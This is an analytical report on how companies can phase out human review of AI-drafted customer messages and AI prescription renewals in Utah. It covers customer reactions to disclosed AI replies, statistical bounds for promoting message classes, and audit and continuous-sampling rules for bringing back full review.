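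The evidence for earlier takeover also comes from comparisons that Alibaba didn't randomise. Workers chose which chats to enter and may have picked those they thought they could save. A proper test would randomly assign some chats to an early handover, for example after the first sign of annoyance, and others to a later one. It would also need to count the extra interruptions, because a more sensitive algorithm would bring workers into many chats that would have ended well without them.

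An employee who takes over from a chatbot can reply too quickly. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, Zhang and Narayandas studied 138 support employees and over 250,000 conversations in an experiment with AI-suggested replies. When an employee answered very fast after a chatbot had failed, customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot. Longer delays improved their mood. Having the employee give their name and mention a detail from the conversation might have the same effect without keeping the customer waiting, but the experiment didn't test this.

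### How customers rate AI replies when they know the source

*Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?*, from the Walton College of Business, describes research in which consumers generally could not tell AI-written replies from employees' replies unless they were told the source. Studies of disclosure can therefore separate the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of labeling it as AI-written.

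In the most useful experiment, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. Participants read replies that physicians or an early version of ChatGPT had written to invented patient messages. The label on each reply named a human author, a computer or nobody. Some labels were false, so the researchers could test the effects of wording and label separately.

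People preferred the AI-written text by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Regardless of who wrote the text, satisfaction was 0.13 points lower with an AI label than with a human one, and 0.09 points lower than with no label. The seriousness of the medical question made no significant difference. Together, the two effects imply that a correctly labelled AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher than a correctly labelled human one. However, physicians had checked the AI texts for accuracy, so the result applies to reviewed drafts.

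In a follow-up survey, participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI use. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was a statement that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". A company could truthfully use similar wording while an employee edits and approves each draft, but it would mislead customers about who had checked the messages once they go out without review.

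Other experiments also found that people respond less favourably when they think they are dealing with a bot. *Service bots turn off customers* (University of Alberta, 2023) describes a study in which people who believed they were dealing with a bot gave lower ratings, whether or not they were right. Most often, they thought the company had automated the service for its own benefit. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers in China, in which response rates fell by about 11% when a voice chatbot disclosed that it was a bot. The drivers were receiving offers of work, so customers who need help may react less strongly.

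Customers can also react badly when a firm doesn't tell them who is answering. *Chatbots in Disguise* reports two laboratory experiments on a food delivery platform, in which participants complained to a chatbot, a ChatGPT-based agent, a human or an unidentified agent. Those who didn't know who was answering were the least satisfied and wrote the most negative messages.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025, *When customers know it's AI*) had 180 people in China and the UK rate replies to food delivery complaints before and after learning whether a human or an AI had written them. The researchers conclude that disclosure damages trust in AI replies to emotional complaints, but their statistical tests more strongly support the finding that human replies benefited from disclosure. Ratings of human replies changed significantly on four of eight measures, while ratings of AI replies changed significantly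 on only one.

Before disclosure, 70% of participants were satisfied with the compensation in the AI replies, compared with 58% for the human ones. The human replies came from real restaurants, some of which denied the problem or blamed the courier. The AI had instructions to cover the qualities that participants would rate, and it offered refunds and free meals that no restaurant had agreed to. On a live support desk, such an offer could be a material error.

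The label effects in the medical survey are far smaller than the 0.858-point fall in Alibaba's unescalated chats. A survey about an invented patient may understate how people react when their own money is involved. Still, given the gap, dislike of AI labels alone is unlikely to explain Alibaba's result. The quality of the conversation probably mattered too.

### Rare errors and newer models

An example chat in Wang and colleagues' appendix shows a kind of mistake that averages can hide. A customer who had paid 653 was refunded only 598. The AI system replied that the refund had gone through and nothing was wrong. When the customer persisted, a worker took over, found that the refund had not covered a service fee, and paid back the rest. A customer who believed the first answer would have lost 55, yet the chat would have counted in the system's favour on two of Alibaba's three measures, because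 it would have ended quickly, with no takeover and possibly no further contact.

Neither firm's published results include a count of such errors. If one in 500 of the 3,874 matched Alibaba chats that nobody took over had contained one, about eight customers would have received a seriously wrong answer, far too few to affect the averages. T-Tech's evaluators read the chats and could have recognised a wrong answer, but at a rate of one per 1,000, a week's sample of 2,800 would contain about three. The tests also lasted only seven to 32 days. A company may not change its refund policy in that time, so the tests might miss errors caused by outdated help pages and templates.

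Both systems are also old. Alibaba built its system in May 2024, and T-Tech used a model with seven billion parameters, small enough to answer quickly at low cost. A stronger model would probably understand more requests and need fewer technical handovers, which accounted for 44.1% of Alibaba's AI chats. But general ability may not be enough. Borovkov and colleagues gave several larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the same session data along with written instructions. The best of them chose the same type of action as the employee 47.78% of the time, compared with 79.15% for T-Tech's small model, which was trained on the firm's own records. These results don't show that the larger models would have given customers worse answers, because they measure how well a model imitates staff, and an employee may have had several correct options.

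It is harder to predict whether newer models would avoid the fall in ratings. Better writing should help if customers disliked Alibaba's system for its stiff replies, but it may not if they objected to dealing with a machine. Better models should also make fewer serious errors, so a test would have to run longer or include more customers to detect them.

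## How much evidence justifies moving to the next stage?

Few companies can run a randomised test for every message class, so most have to decide whether to promote a class based on how many drafts reviewers read under full review and how many errors they found. Even a class with no recorded errors may not be ready for the next stage, because a short clean record is compatible with a surprisingly high error rate.

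### What a clean record proves

If a share p of messages is wrong, the chance that n messages in a row are correct is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. For small error rates, the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 250 clean messages, the true error rate could therefore be as high as 1.2%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. Getting the bound below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean messages, or 100 days of refund replies at the invented company.

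These figures hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a third, a true error rate of 3% shows up as 1% in the record, so each bound triples.

| Messages with no recorded error | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch a third | Days of refund replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% | Less than 1 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% | Less than 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.3 |
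| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 100 |

The catch rate is uncertain. A team that corrects 33 of 100 planted errors could have a true catch rate of 25%, so a cautious company would use 12/n. It may be cheaper to give a smaller sample to more careful readers.

The more an error costs, the lower the bound must be. If a review costs $1 and catches a third of errors, and an undetected error costs $600, the cost rule for confidence scores justifies reviewing drafts whose chance of error is above 0.5%. To show that a class of messages is below that limit, the company needs about 600 drafts in which careful readers find no errors, or 1,800 if ordinary reviewers check them. If an error costs $60, the limit is 5%, and 60 or 180 drafts are enough. The company would need to show an error rate below one in 10,000 only if an error cost about $30,000.

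Requiring zero errors also holds back good classes. Suppose the limit is 1%, so that a class must show 300 drafts without an error. A class with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing, and even one with a rate of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allows some errors holds back fewer good classes. Four errors in 1,000 drafts also put the upper bound on the error rate just under 1%, and if up to four are allowed, the class with the 0.5% rate passes 44% of the time and the one with the 0.1% rate almost always passes. The company has to set the number of errors allowed before it starts counting.

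These bounds all depend on messages being independent draws from an unchanging mix. If the company collects its 1,000 refund replies in the three days after a product recall, most will concern the same product and policy, so they are weak evidence about refunds in general. Reviewing the same number over several weeks gives better evidence without any extra reading.

The record must also come from drafts like those that will go out unread. A company that wants to stop reviewing drafts that score above 0.9 can count only drafts that scored above 0.9. In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 drafts did, so even if none of them had errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.5%. Messages built from templates can't count as evidence about newly written replies.

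### Classes that pass by luck

Suppose the hypothetical company divides its messages into 50 classes, each with a true error rate of 3%, and promotes any class in which reviewers find no errors in 100 consecutive messages. If reviewers catch every error, each class has a 4.8% chance of passing (0.97^100). On average, two or three of the 50 will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 91%. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, about 18 will pass.

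The promoted classes are no better than the others. When a later audit finds errors in 3% of their messages, managers may conclude that the AI system has deteriorated, although it has not changed and the earlier results were better only by chance.

Luck matters less when most classes are good. If 40 of the 50 classes had an error rate of 0.1% and the other ten had a rate of 3%, about 36 of the good classes would pass, and usually none of the bad ones would. But a company that already knew its classes had these error rates would have little need for the test.

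Waiting for a clean run makes the problem worse. If the company checks a class continuously and promotes it as soon as the last 100 messages are clean, every class will eventually pass. With a 3% error rate, the first such run takes about 670 messages on average. Refund replies would reach that number in just over two days.

A second test on fresh messages removes most of the classes that passed by luck, because each again has only a 4.8% chance of passing. Alternatively, the company can divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the 50 classes, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do with thresholds. Each class then needs about 227 clean messages instead of 100 to rule out a 3% error rate. In either case, the count should begin on a date chosen in advance, so that nobody can start it just after the last error.

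### What to count

The easiest figure to collect is the approval rate, the share of drafts that reviewers send unchanged. But reviewers reject sound drafts when they prefer their own wording, as T-Tech's employees often did, and approve wrong drafts when they miss the error. A rising rate can mean that drafts are improving or that reviewers are getting tired.

Edit distance measures how much reviewers change a draft, usually by counting the characters or words they insert, delete or replace. It helps estimate how much typing the software saves, but it is a poor measure of how harmful an error would have been. Correcting Maya's refund from $65 to $40 changes two characters, while adding "I'm sorry for the trouble, Maya." changes more than 30.

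Approval rate and average edit distance don't measure how serious errors are, so ranking classes of messages by either can put a riskier class first. For example, reviewers might check 1,000 drafts in each of two classes, editing 150 in the first, always to make the tone warmer, and ten in the second, each time to correct a refund amount. The first class is safer to promote, even though the second has a higher approval rate (99% compared with 85%) and a tiny average edit distance.

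Reviewers need to record why they changed a draft so that the company can count material errors separately from style changes. The company should also group material errors by how much harm they could do and set a limit for each group. For example, a class of messages might be allowed a few wrong parcel dates in 1,000 messages but no unauthorised promise of a large refund. The class moves to the next stage only when it meets every limit.

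The worst errors are usually the rarest, so the record contains the least evidence about them. If one refund reply in 10,000 causes serious harm, a sample of 1,000 will miss the problem about nine times out of ten. Staff can look for such failures by writing difficult requests, such as one from a customer who mentions a fraud in passing. These tests can reveal that the system is able to fail, but they can't measure how often it does.

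### Utah's schedule for prescription renewals

The clearest public schedule for withdrawing review comes from medicine. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for people in Utah. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It can't start new treatments, change doses or renew controlled substances.

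Utah lets companies test AI products under a temporary exemption from some state rules. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

| Phase | Cases | Physicians' review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
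| 1 | First 250 patients | Every AI renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement between physician and AI, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every AI renewal decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, escalated cases each quarter, overall results each year | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

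Phase two is a useful step that the usual four stages for customer messages lack. The software acts without waiting for approval, but physicians still check every decision afterward, so the company keeps measuring the error rate across all cases. This step saves no reading time, and a patient may collect a wrong prescription before anyone notices the error.

The signed agreement requires 250 patients in total in the first phase, and a review of every decision for the next 1,000 in the second. Some press accounts differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would require far more reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

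The agreement names benchmarks but sets no passing scores. For instance, it requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't state what level of agreement would allow the pilot to move on. A company that copied this schedule for customer messages would know when to review the results, but would still have to decide which results justify moving to the next stage.

A later Utah pilot, in which Legion's AI system renews psychiatric prescriptions, does have pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. The first mark allows at most four disagreements, which is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. The second allows at most nine, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%. These targets are demanding, but passing them on samples of this size wouldn't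 prove that Legion's system meets them in the long run.

Even if Doctronic's first two phases, covering 1,250 patients with one renewal each, produced no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 0.24%. A fault that harmed one patient in 10,000 would have only a 12% chance of appearing in those phases. There is even less evidence for individual medicines. Doctronic's list has 191 drugs, so phase one provides little more than one patient per drug on average, and most of those patients will be taking the common drugs. A support team has the same problem if it reviews 250 messages across dozens of classes and then moves every class to the next stage together.

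### The first results and the dispute over them

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician instead asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

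The 97% figure was calculated in a way that favors the AI. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. To catch mistaken approvals as well as mistaken objections, second physicians would also have had to review a sample of the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and apparently knew what the AI had recommended, which could have made them more inclined to agree with it.

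The sample was small. If it included 250 cases, about 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the 95% interval around 91% would be about 86% to 95%. Neither 91% nor 97% would have met Legion's threshold.

But physicians also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. If that is right, a physician whose work was checked by a colleague might not reach a 98% pass mark. A company should measure how often two of its own reviewers agree on the same drafts before setting a pass mark. Otherwise, a sound class of messages could fail because reviewers' tastes differ, or reviewers could learn to approve drafts they would once have questioned.

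The severity of the disagreements is more informative than their number. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had graded the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk and rated none of the reported cases above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to break the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

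The AI escalated the other 28% of cases instead of approving the renewal. Physicians thought 69% of these escalations were right and 31% were overcautious. Overcaution takes extra time but does not reduce safety, so it is a reasonable fault in a new system.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter of 20 April, before these results appeared, and asked the state to suspend the program immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They argued that each refill is an occasion to adjust a dose, look for side effects or notice that a treatment has stopped working. The American College of Physicians also opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician's review at the time of renewal.

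The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They also said that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

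The reply is a good defence of phase one, but the board was mainly worried about phase two, when physicians would no longer review each renewal first. The early results partly support that concern. Physicians wanted more information on 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, and in phase two those prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy before anyone asked for it. Second physicians considered most of these requests unnecessary, so the number of unsafe renewals was probably much smaller. "Consistent safety" also still has no numerical definition.

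The dispute led the state to set up a joint working group with the board and begin an independent evaluation. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, a medical policy journal, that had called for such an evaluation and for public reporting of results. The state also dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The rest of the pilot continues, so the change is equivalent to demoting a single class of customer messages.

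Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, also describes a physician approving every renewal, but it uses the figures from May. The long first phase could mean that few patients have signed up or that the state wants more evidence.

Newer pilots in Utah match the review schedule to the risk. Nolla Health's system prescribes acne creams and gels, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, then at least 10% each month. The medical board chose the physician who oversees these reviews. Two other companies need written approval from regulators to reduce human oversight. Support teams could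 similarly have someone outside the team that runs the AI system check the record and sign off on each move to the next stage.

### When the record should start again

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because so many escalations had been overcautious. That may well be sensible, but the 91% was measured before any such tuning. If the tuned system also approved exactly the cases that physicians had called overcautious, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%, and roughly one approval in nine would be of a kind the AI had never approved before. The agreement provides for regular updates to the system but doesn't require the count of 250 patients to restart after an update.

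A record is evidence about one combination of model, instructions, source material and requests. When any of these changes, the company should restart the count for every class of message the change could affect.

A new language model affects all classes of message at once, including those the company promoted long ago. Even if it is better on average, it may make different mistakes, such as summarising a condition that the old model always copied in full. Changing the prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request, carries the same risk. A line asking for shorter replies could lead the model to omit the deadline from a refund message. If a vendor can update its model without notice, the company can't know which version wrote the drafts it has reviewed, so it should ask for a fixed version and store the version number with every draft.

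A policy change can make drafts wrong even when the software stays the same. When the example company shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the record for refund and return messages shows only that drafts matched the old rule. The record for password resets still applies, because the return period doesn't affect those messages. A new product affects any class of messages in which customers ask about it, because none of the reviewed drafts dealt with its faults, prices or delivery terms.

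Restarting from zero after every small edit would be wasteful, and staff might put off useful improvements to avoid it. After a change of model or prompt, the company can reduce the work by running the new version on, say, 1,000 recent requests that already have checked replies, and comparing the amounts, dates, promises and conditions in the new drafts with those in the checked replies. If 950 drafts agree on all of these, reviewers need to read only the other 50. They should also review live drafts for a while, as T-Tech's employees do after retraining, since the stored requests may no longer resemble what customers are asking.

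A replay can mislead after a policy change because the stored answers are out of date. If the policy used to give customers 30 days, drafts that still say 30 days would match the stored answers, and correct drafts would show up as differences. Someone has to update the stored answers before running the replay.

Frequent model changes also limit how much evidence a company can collect. If it replaces the model every 30 days and restarts each count, refund replies can accumulate at most 9,000 clean messages per version. The upper bound on the error rate would then be about one in 3,000 if reviewers catch every error, or one in 1,000 if they catch a third. A class with ten messages a day would reach only 300, which gives bounds of 1% and 3% under the same assumptions. For a small class in which a single error could cost thousands of dollars, no achievable record would justify moving to the next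 stage, and the company should keep reviewing every draft.

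## How large must a random audit be, and when should full review return?

A class of messages can get worse after promotion, for instance when a policy or the model changes. Once drafts go out unread, the company relies on a random audit, in which people read a share f of sent messages. It also needs a rule, written in advance, for when to return the class to full review. The best-developed rules come from factories and border inspection, and some of their assumptions don't hold for customer messages.

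### Detection lag

Suppose auditors select each sent message at random with probability f. The chance that they select none of the first n bad messages is (1 − f)^n. Adding up these chances for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the detection lag, 1/f, which is the average number of bad messages sent up to and including the first one selected. At f = 2%, the lag is 50 bad messages.

A random audit of 2% of messages takes an average of 50 bad messages to catch one, if auditors notice every error they read. This lag is the same whatever the error rate, but a class of messages with more errors reaches 50 sooner. If auditors read a fraction f of messages and notice a fraction s of the errors in them, the lag is 1/(f × s). Auditors who notice only a third of errors therefore have a lag of 150 bad messages.

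| Share of 300 daily refund replies that are wrong | Bad replies per day | Average lag at f = 2% | Lag if auditors catch a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 17 days | 50 days |
| 10% | 30 | 1.7 days | 5 days |
| 100%, such as an outdated deadline in every reply | 300 | 4 hours | 12 hours |

The lag can be much longer than average. Even if auditors catch every error they read, in one case in 20 about 150 bad messages go out before they find one. If auditors read the week's sample every Friday, a selected message also waits three or four days on average, and at an error rate of 1%, about ten more bad refund replies go out in that time.

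The lag depends on the share of messages that auditors read, while the precision of the measured error rate depends mainly on how many they read. *Adaptive sampling method to monitor low-risk pathways with limited surveillance resources* (2023), a study of border inspection, discusses a fixed sample of 600 items, which has a 95% chance of including at least one contaminated item if 0.5% are contaminated, in agreement with the 3/n bound. An audit of 2% of refund replies covers six a day, so it would take 100 days to reach 600. In a class with 30,000 messages a day, the same share would reach 600 in one day, but the lag would still be 50 bad messages.

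### Reading more in small and costly classes

Suppose auditors at the invented company have time to read 200 messages a day, or 2% of the total. They could read 60 of the 300 refund replies (20%) and 140 of the other 9,700 messages (1.4%). For refunds, the lag would fall from 50 bad messages to five, or from 17 days to less than two at an error rate of 1%. For the other messages, it would rise from 50 bad messages to 69.

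If each bad message costs L and auditors read a share f of messages, a fault costs L/f on average before they find it. When faults are equally likely to start in any class and total reading time is fixed, the total cost is lowest if f is proportional to √(L/N), where N is the number of messages a day in the class. Auditors should therefore read a larger share of a class if its errors are costly or its volume is small. If a refund error costs $60 and any other error costs $5, and all other messages are treated as one class, the formula gives shares of about 25% for refunds and 1.3% for the rest. The split above is close to this, and one fault in each group would cost about $650 in total, compared with $3,250 if auditors read 2% of both.

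Very small classes may need a complete audit. If a class has ten messages a day and one is wrong, a 2% sample will take 50 days on average to include a wrong one. Reading all ten takes ten minutes a day.

The company must weight the results of uneven sampling, as it does when it samples high-scoring drafts. Over ten days, auditors would read 600 of 3,000 refund replies and 1,400 of 97,000 other messages. Suppose they find 30 errors in the refund replies and 14 in the rest. Without weights, the overall error rate would be 2.2% (44 in 2,000). But each sampled refund reply represents five sent ones, so the 30 refund errors represent 150 bad replies. Each of the other sampled messages represents about 69, so the 14 errors there represent 970 bad messages. The weighted total is 1,120 bad messages in 100,000, or 1.12%. Every class needs at least a small sample, because weighting cannot estimate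 the error rate of a class that nobody reads.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge published a rule in 1943 for switching between full inspection and sampling. Hryniewicz (2011) reviews the rule and its later variants in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*. Reviewers applying the rule to messages read every draft until *i* drafts in a row are correct, then read only a random share *f*. As soon as they find an error, they return to full review and restart the count.

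Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong and q = 1 − p the share that are right. On average, the two periods have these lengths, measured in messages:

- full review: u = (1 − q^i) / (p × q^i)
- sampling: v = 1 / (f × p)

The sampling period is as long as the detection lag, 1/(f × p) messages, because that many messages contain 1/f bad ones. The share of messages that fall in full-review periods is u/(u + v). The table gives this share for i = 100 and f = 5%, assuming reviewers catch every error they read and correct it before the message goes out.

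| Error rate of drafts | Average full-review period | Average sampling period | Share of messages in full-review periods | Bad messages sent per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 130 messages | 4,000 messages | 3% | 46 |
| 1% | 173 | 2,000 | 8% | 87 |
| 2.5% | 463 | 800 | 37% | 150 |
| 5% | 3,358 | 400 | 89% | 51 |

Customers receive fewer bad messages at an error rate of 5% than at 1%. Each sampling period contains 20 bad messages on average. Reviewers find and correct one, and the other 19 go out. Sampling periods occur once every 2,173 messages at a 1% error rate but only once every 3,758 at 5%, because reviewers take longer to see the 100 correct drafts in a row required before sampling can resume.

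The share of sent messages that are bad peaks at 1.5%, when the error rate is about 2.5%. Statisticians call this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. It holds for any constant error rate, so the company doesn't have to know the rate in advance. However, reviewers have to read a lot of messages to maintain this limit. At a 5% error rate, each return to full review would last about 11 days for refund replies.

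### When the sampled message has already gone out

Reviewers who pull random drafts before sending can remove the bad ones they find, as a factory inspector removes defective items. An audit samples messages that have already reached customers, so each sampling period lets out 20 bad messages instead of 19. This changes the result only slightly, to 92 bad messages per 10,000 at an error rate of 1% and 53 at 5%.

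Delay matters more. If full review returns a day after the auditors' sample includes a bad message, another 300 refund replies go out unread. On average, three of them are bad at a 1% error rate and 15 at a 5% rate. The totals become 93 and 86 per 10,000, so most of the extra protection against bad drafts disappears. The company should have auditors read the sample within hours, or draw it before the replies go out.

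It also has to deal with the bad messages that nobody sampled. Derman, Johns and Lieberman's *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* changed what inspectors do when they find a defect. In one version that Hryniewicz describes, inspectors also check the rest of the block the defective item came from. For messages, the cause of the error is a better guide to finding other bad messages than position in the queue. If the error is an outdated return period, staff should search for every reply that has mentioned it since the policy changed, and send corrections.

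### Less abrupt returns

With i = 100 and f = 5%, refund replies with an error rate of 1% would return to full review about once a week. Hryniewicz considers this frequent switching the weakest point of Dodge's plan. In 1951, Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, proposed two variants. In one of them, CSP-2, inspectors keep sampling after the first defect and return to full inspection only if they find another within a set number of sampled items, usually i. At an error rate of 0.5%, the next 100 sampled messages have a 61% chance of containing no errors, so a class this accurate usually avoids full review. At 5%, a second error is almost certain, but full review returns only after about 40 bad messages, twice as many as under Dodge's original plan.

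CSP-3 adds a check for sudden faults. After the first defect, inspectors examine the next four items, and any defect among them brings back full inspection immediately. If a policy change has made every refund reply wrong, the next one will do so. If only 5% are wrong, the four extra checks have a 19% chance of finding another error, so the company will usually have to rely on the CSP-2 rule.

Australia uses plans of this kind at its border. According to the Department of Agriculture's *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)*, importers of products such as dried apricots must pass a set number of consecutive checks to earn a lower inspection rate. Software then selects goods at random at that rate, and a failure returns the importer to 100% inspection. The department sets the number of checks and the lower rate separately for each type of import, much as a support team could for each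 message class. *When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?* (2017) cites earlier studies in which CSP-3 let through a smaller amount of contaminated material than random sampling did. That supports adjusting inspection to recent results, but border officers can hold goods until they have inspected them.

### The switching rules of ISO 2859

Under ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1, 2026), inspectors accept or reject a whole lot according to the number of errors in a sample. For a support desk, a lot could be one day's messages in one class. ISO intends the standard for records and administrative procedures as well as goods.

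SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the main rules, which date from the 1999 edition:

| Current inspection | Event | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two lots refused within five or fewer in a row | Tightened inspection |
| Normal | A score for good results reaches 30 | Reduced inspection |
| Reduced | One lot refused | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | Five lots in a row accepted | Normal inspection |
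| Tightened | Five lots refused | Stop sampling inspection |

Suppose auditors read 50 of each day's 300 refund replies and accept the day if they find no more than one error. This simplified plan is not from the standard's tables. At an error rate of 1%, about 9% of days would fail, and the chance of two failures within a given five-day period would be about 7%. At an error rate of 5%, those figures would rise to 72% and 98%. The second failure would then come after about three days on average, and about 42 bad replies would have gone out by that time. A rule that waits for two failures in five days reacts less to a single stray error than Dodge's plan does, but it takes longer to detect a fault.

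Tightened inspection means a stricter test, which doesn't help customers who have already received a bad reply. When a day's audit fails, staff should therefore read the other 250 replies and send corrections. The last step is to stop inspection until the producer has improved the process. A support desk could stop using the AI system for that class of message and have employees write the replies.

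The new edition also lets inspectors skip entire lots. Under ISO's final draft of 2025, after ten lots with good enough results, they can check only two lots in five, chosen at random. This would work badly for a support desk. If every refund reply became wrong overnight, an average of one and a half days, or 450 replies, would pass before the next audited day. Checking a smaller sample every day would take no more reading and would probably reveal the fault on the first day.

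### Gradual drift

Rules that depend on a single bad day can miss a slow decline in quality. Suppose auditors read 60 refund replies a day and the error rate rises from 1% to 3%. The daily sample would then contain an average of 1.8 errors, up from 0.6. A day with three errors would not prove that the rate had changed, because even at 1%, three or more errors would occur about one day in 45.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) combines evidence from many days. Each day, the company adds the day's error count to a running total and subtracts an allowance k, but never lets the total fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit h. With k = 1 and h = 5, daily counts of 2, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2 errors give totals of 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, so the alarm sounds on the sixth day.

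With these settings, the company would get a false alarm about once every 650 days at an error rate of 1%. If the rate jumped to 3%, the alarm would come after about a week on average, and customers would receive about 60 bad replies in that time. But auditors who catch only a third of errors would record a rate of 1% when the true rate is 3%, and the alarm would then come after about 650 days. The company should therefore base k and h on the error rate its auditors normally record.

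Hryniewicz describes a plan by Bourke that uses cumulative sums (CUSUMs) to decide when to switch between full inspection and sampling. In Bourke's examples, this plan switched much less often than Dodge's original plan or CSP-2 when all had the same limit on outgoing defects.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data, so a manager who recalculates it every day will eventually see a false alarm. A confidence sequence addresses this with a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate, however often the manager checks.

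One way to build the confidence sequence is to test every possible error rate and keep those not ruled out. To test the hypothesis that the rate is at most 1%, the company starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 3 for each wrong message and by about 0.98 for each correct one. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 3% error rate divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate stays at or below 1%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the company rejects the hypothesis if it does. With the daily counts above, the score reaches about 52 on the fifth day.

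This method reacts slowly after a long good period. If the error rate is exactly 1% for 100 days, the score becomes so small that a rise to 3% would take roughly another 74 days to show. A CUSUM avoids this because its total can't fall below zero, so it is the better alarm for drift. A confidence sequence is suited to describing the long-run error rate.

### Errors that come in clusters

Dodge's limit of 1.5% assumes statistical control, which Derman and colleagues define as a constant error rate with errors occurring independently from item to item. An outdated help page violates both conditions, since replies can be correct on Monday and all wrong on Tuesday.

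The detection lag doesn't depend on these conditions, because auditors choose messages at random regardless of the pattern of errors. The calculated lag can be wrong if auditors instead take every 20th message, which Dodge's plan allows, and the software processes similar requests in a regular cycle. Choosing each message at random avoids this problem.

The quality limit changes much more. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without statistical control the plan still has a limit of (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i), which is 15.8% for i = 100 and f = 5%. In the worst case, reviewers see 100 correct drafts, and then every draft is wrong until they find an error. On average, 19 of every 120 messages are then bad.

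Hryniewicz notes the objection that this would require an omniscient "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. A support team could accidentally create a milder version of the problem. If engineers hold back a new prompt until a class has passed full review, the drafts change just as people stop reading every one. The company can prevent this by restarting the clean run after each change.

A sudden jump in the error rate is more realistic. Hryniewicz gives Hillier's formula for how many bad messages such a jump can let through beyond the ordinary limit. For this plan, the average is about 17, even if every draft becomes wrong. For an outdated refund deadline, this figure is a better guide than either quality limit.

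### Reviewers who miss errors

Dodge's formulas also assume perfect inspection. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, a class with a 5% error rate appears to have a rate of 1.7%. Sampling then resumes after about 260 messages instead of 3,358, because reviewers see 100 apparently correct drafts in a row sooner. Full-review periods cover 18% of messages instead of 89%. If sampled messages are audited after sending, about 470 bad messages per 10,000 go out, compared with 53 under perfect inspection.

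Reviewing more drafts wouldn't be enough, because even permanent full review would let 333 bad messages per 10,000 reach customers. The plan's protection against very bad drafts depends on full review stopping them. If planted errors show a low catch rate, it is safer to have employees write the replies until someone has fixed the cause.

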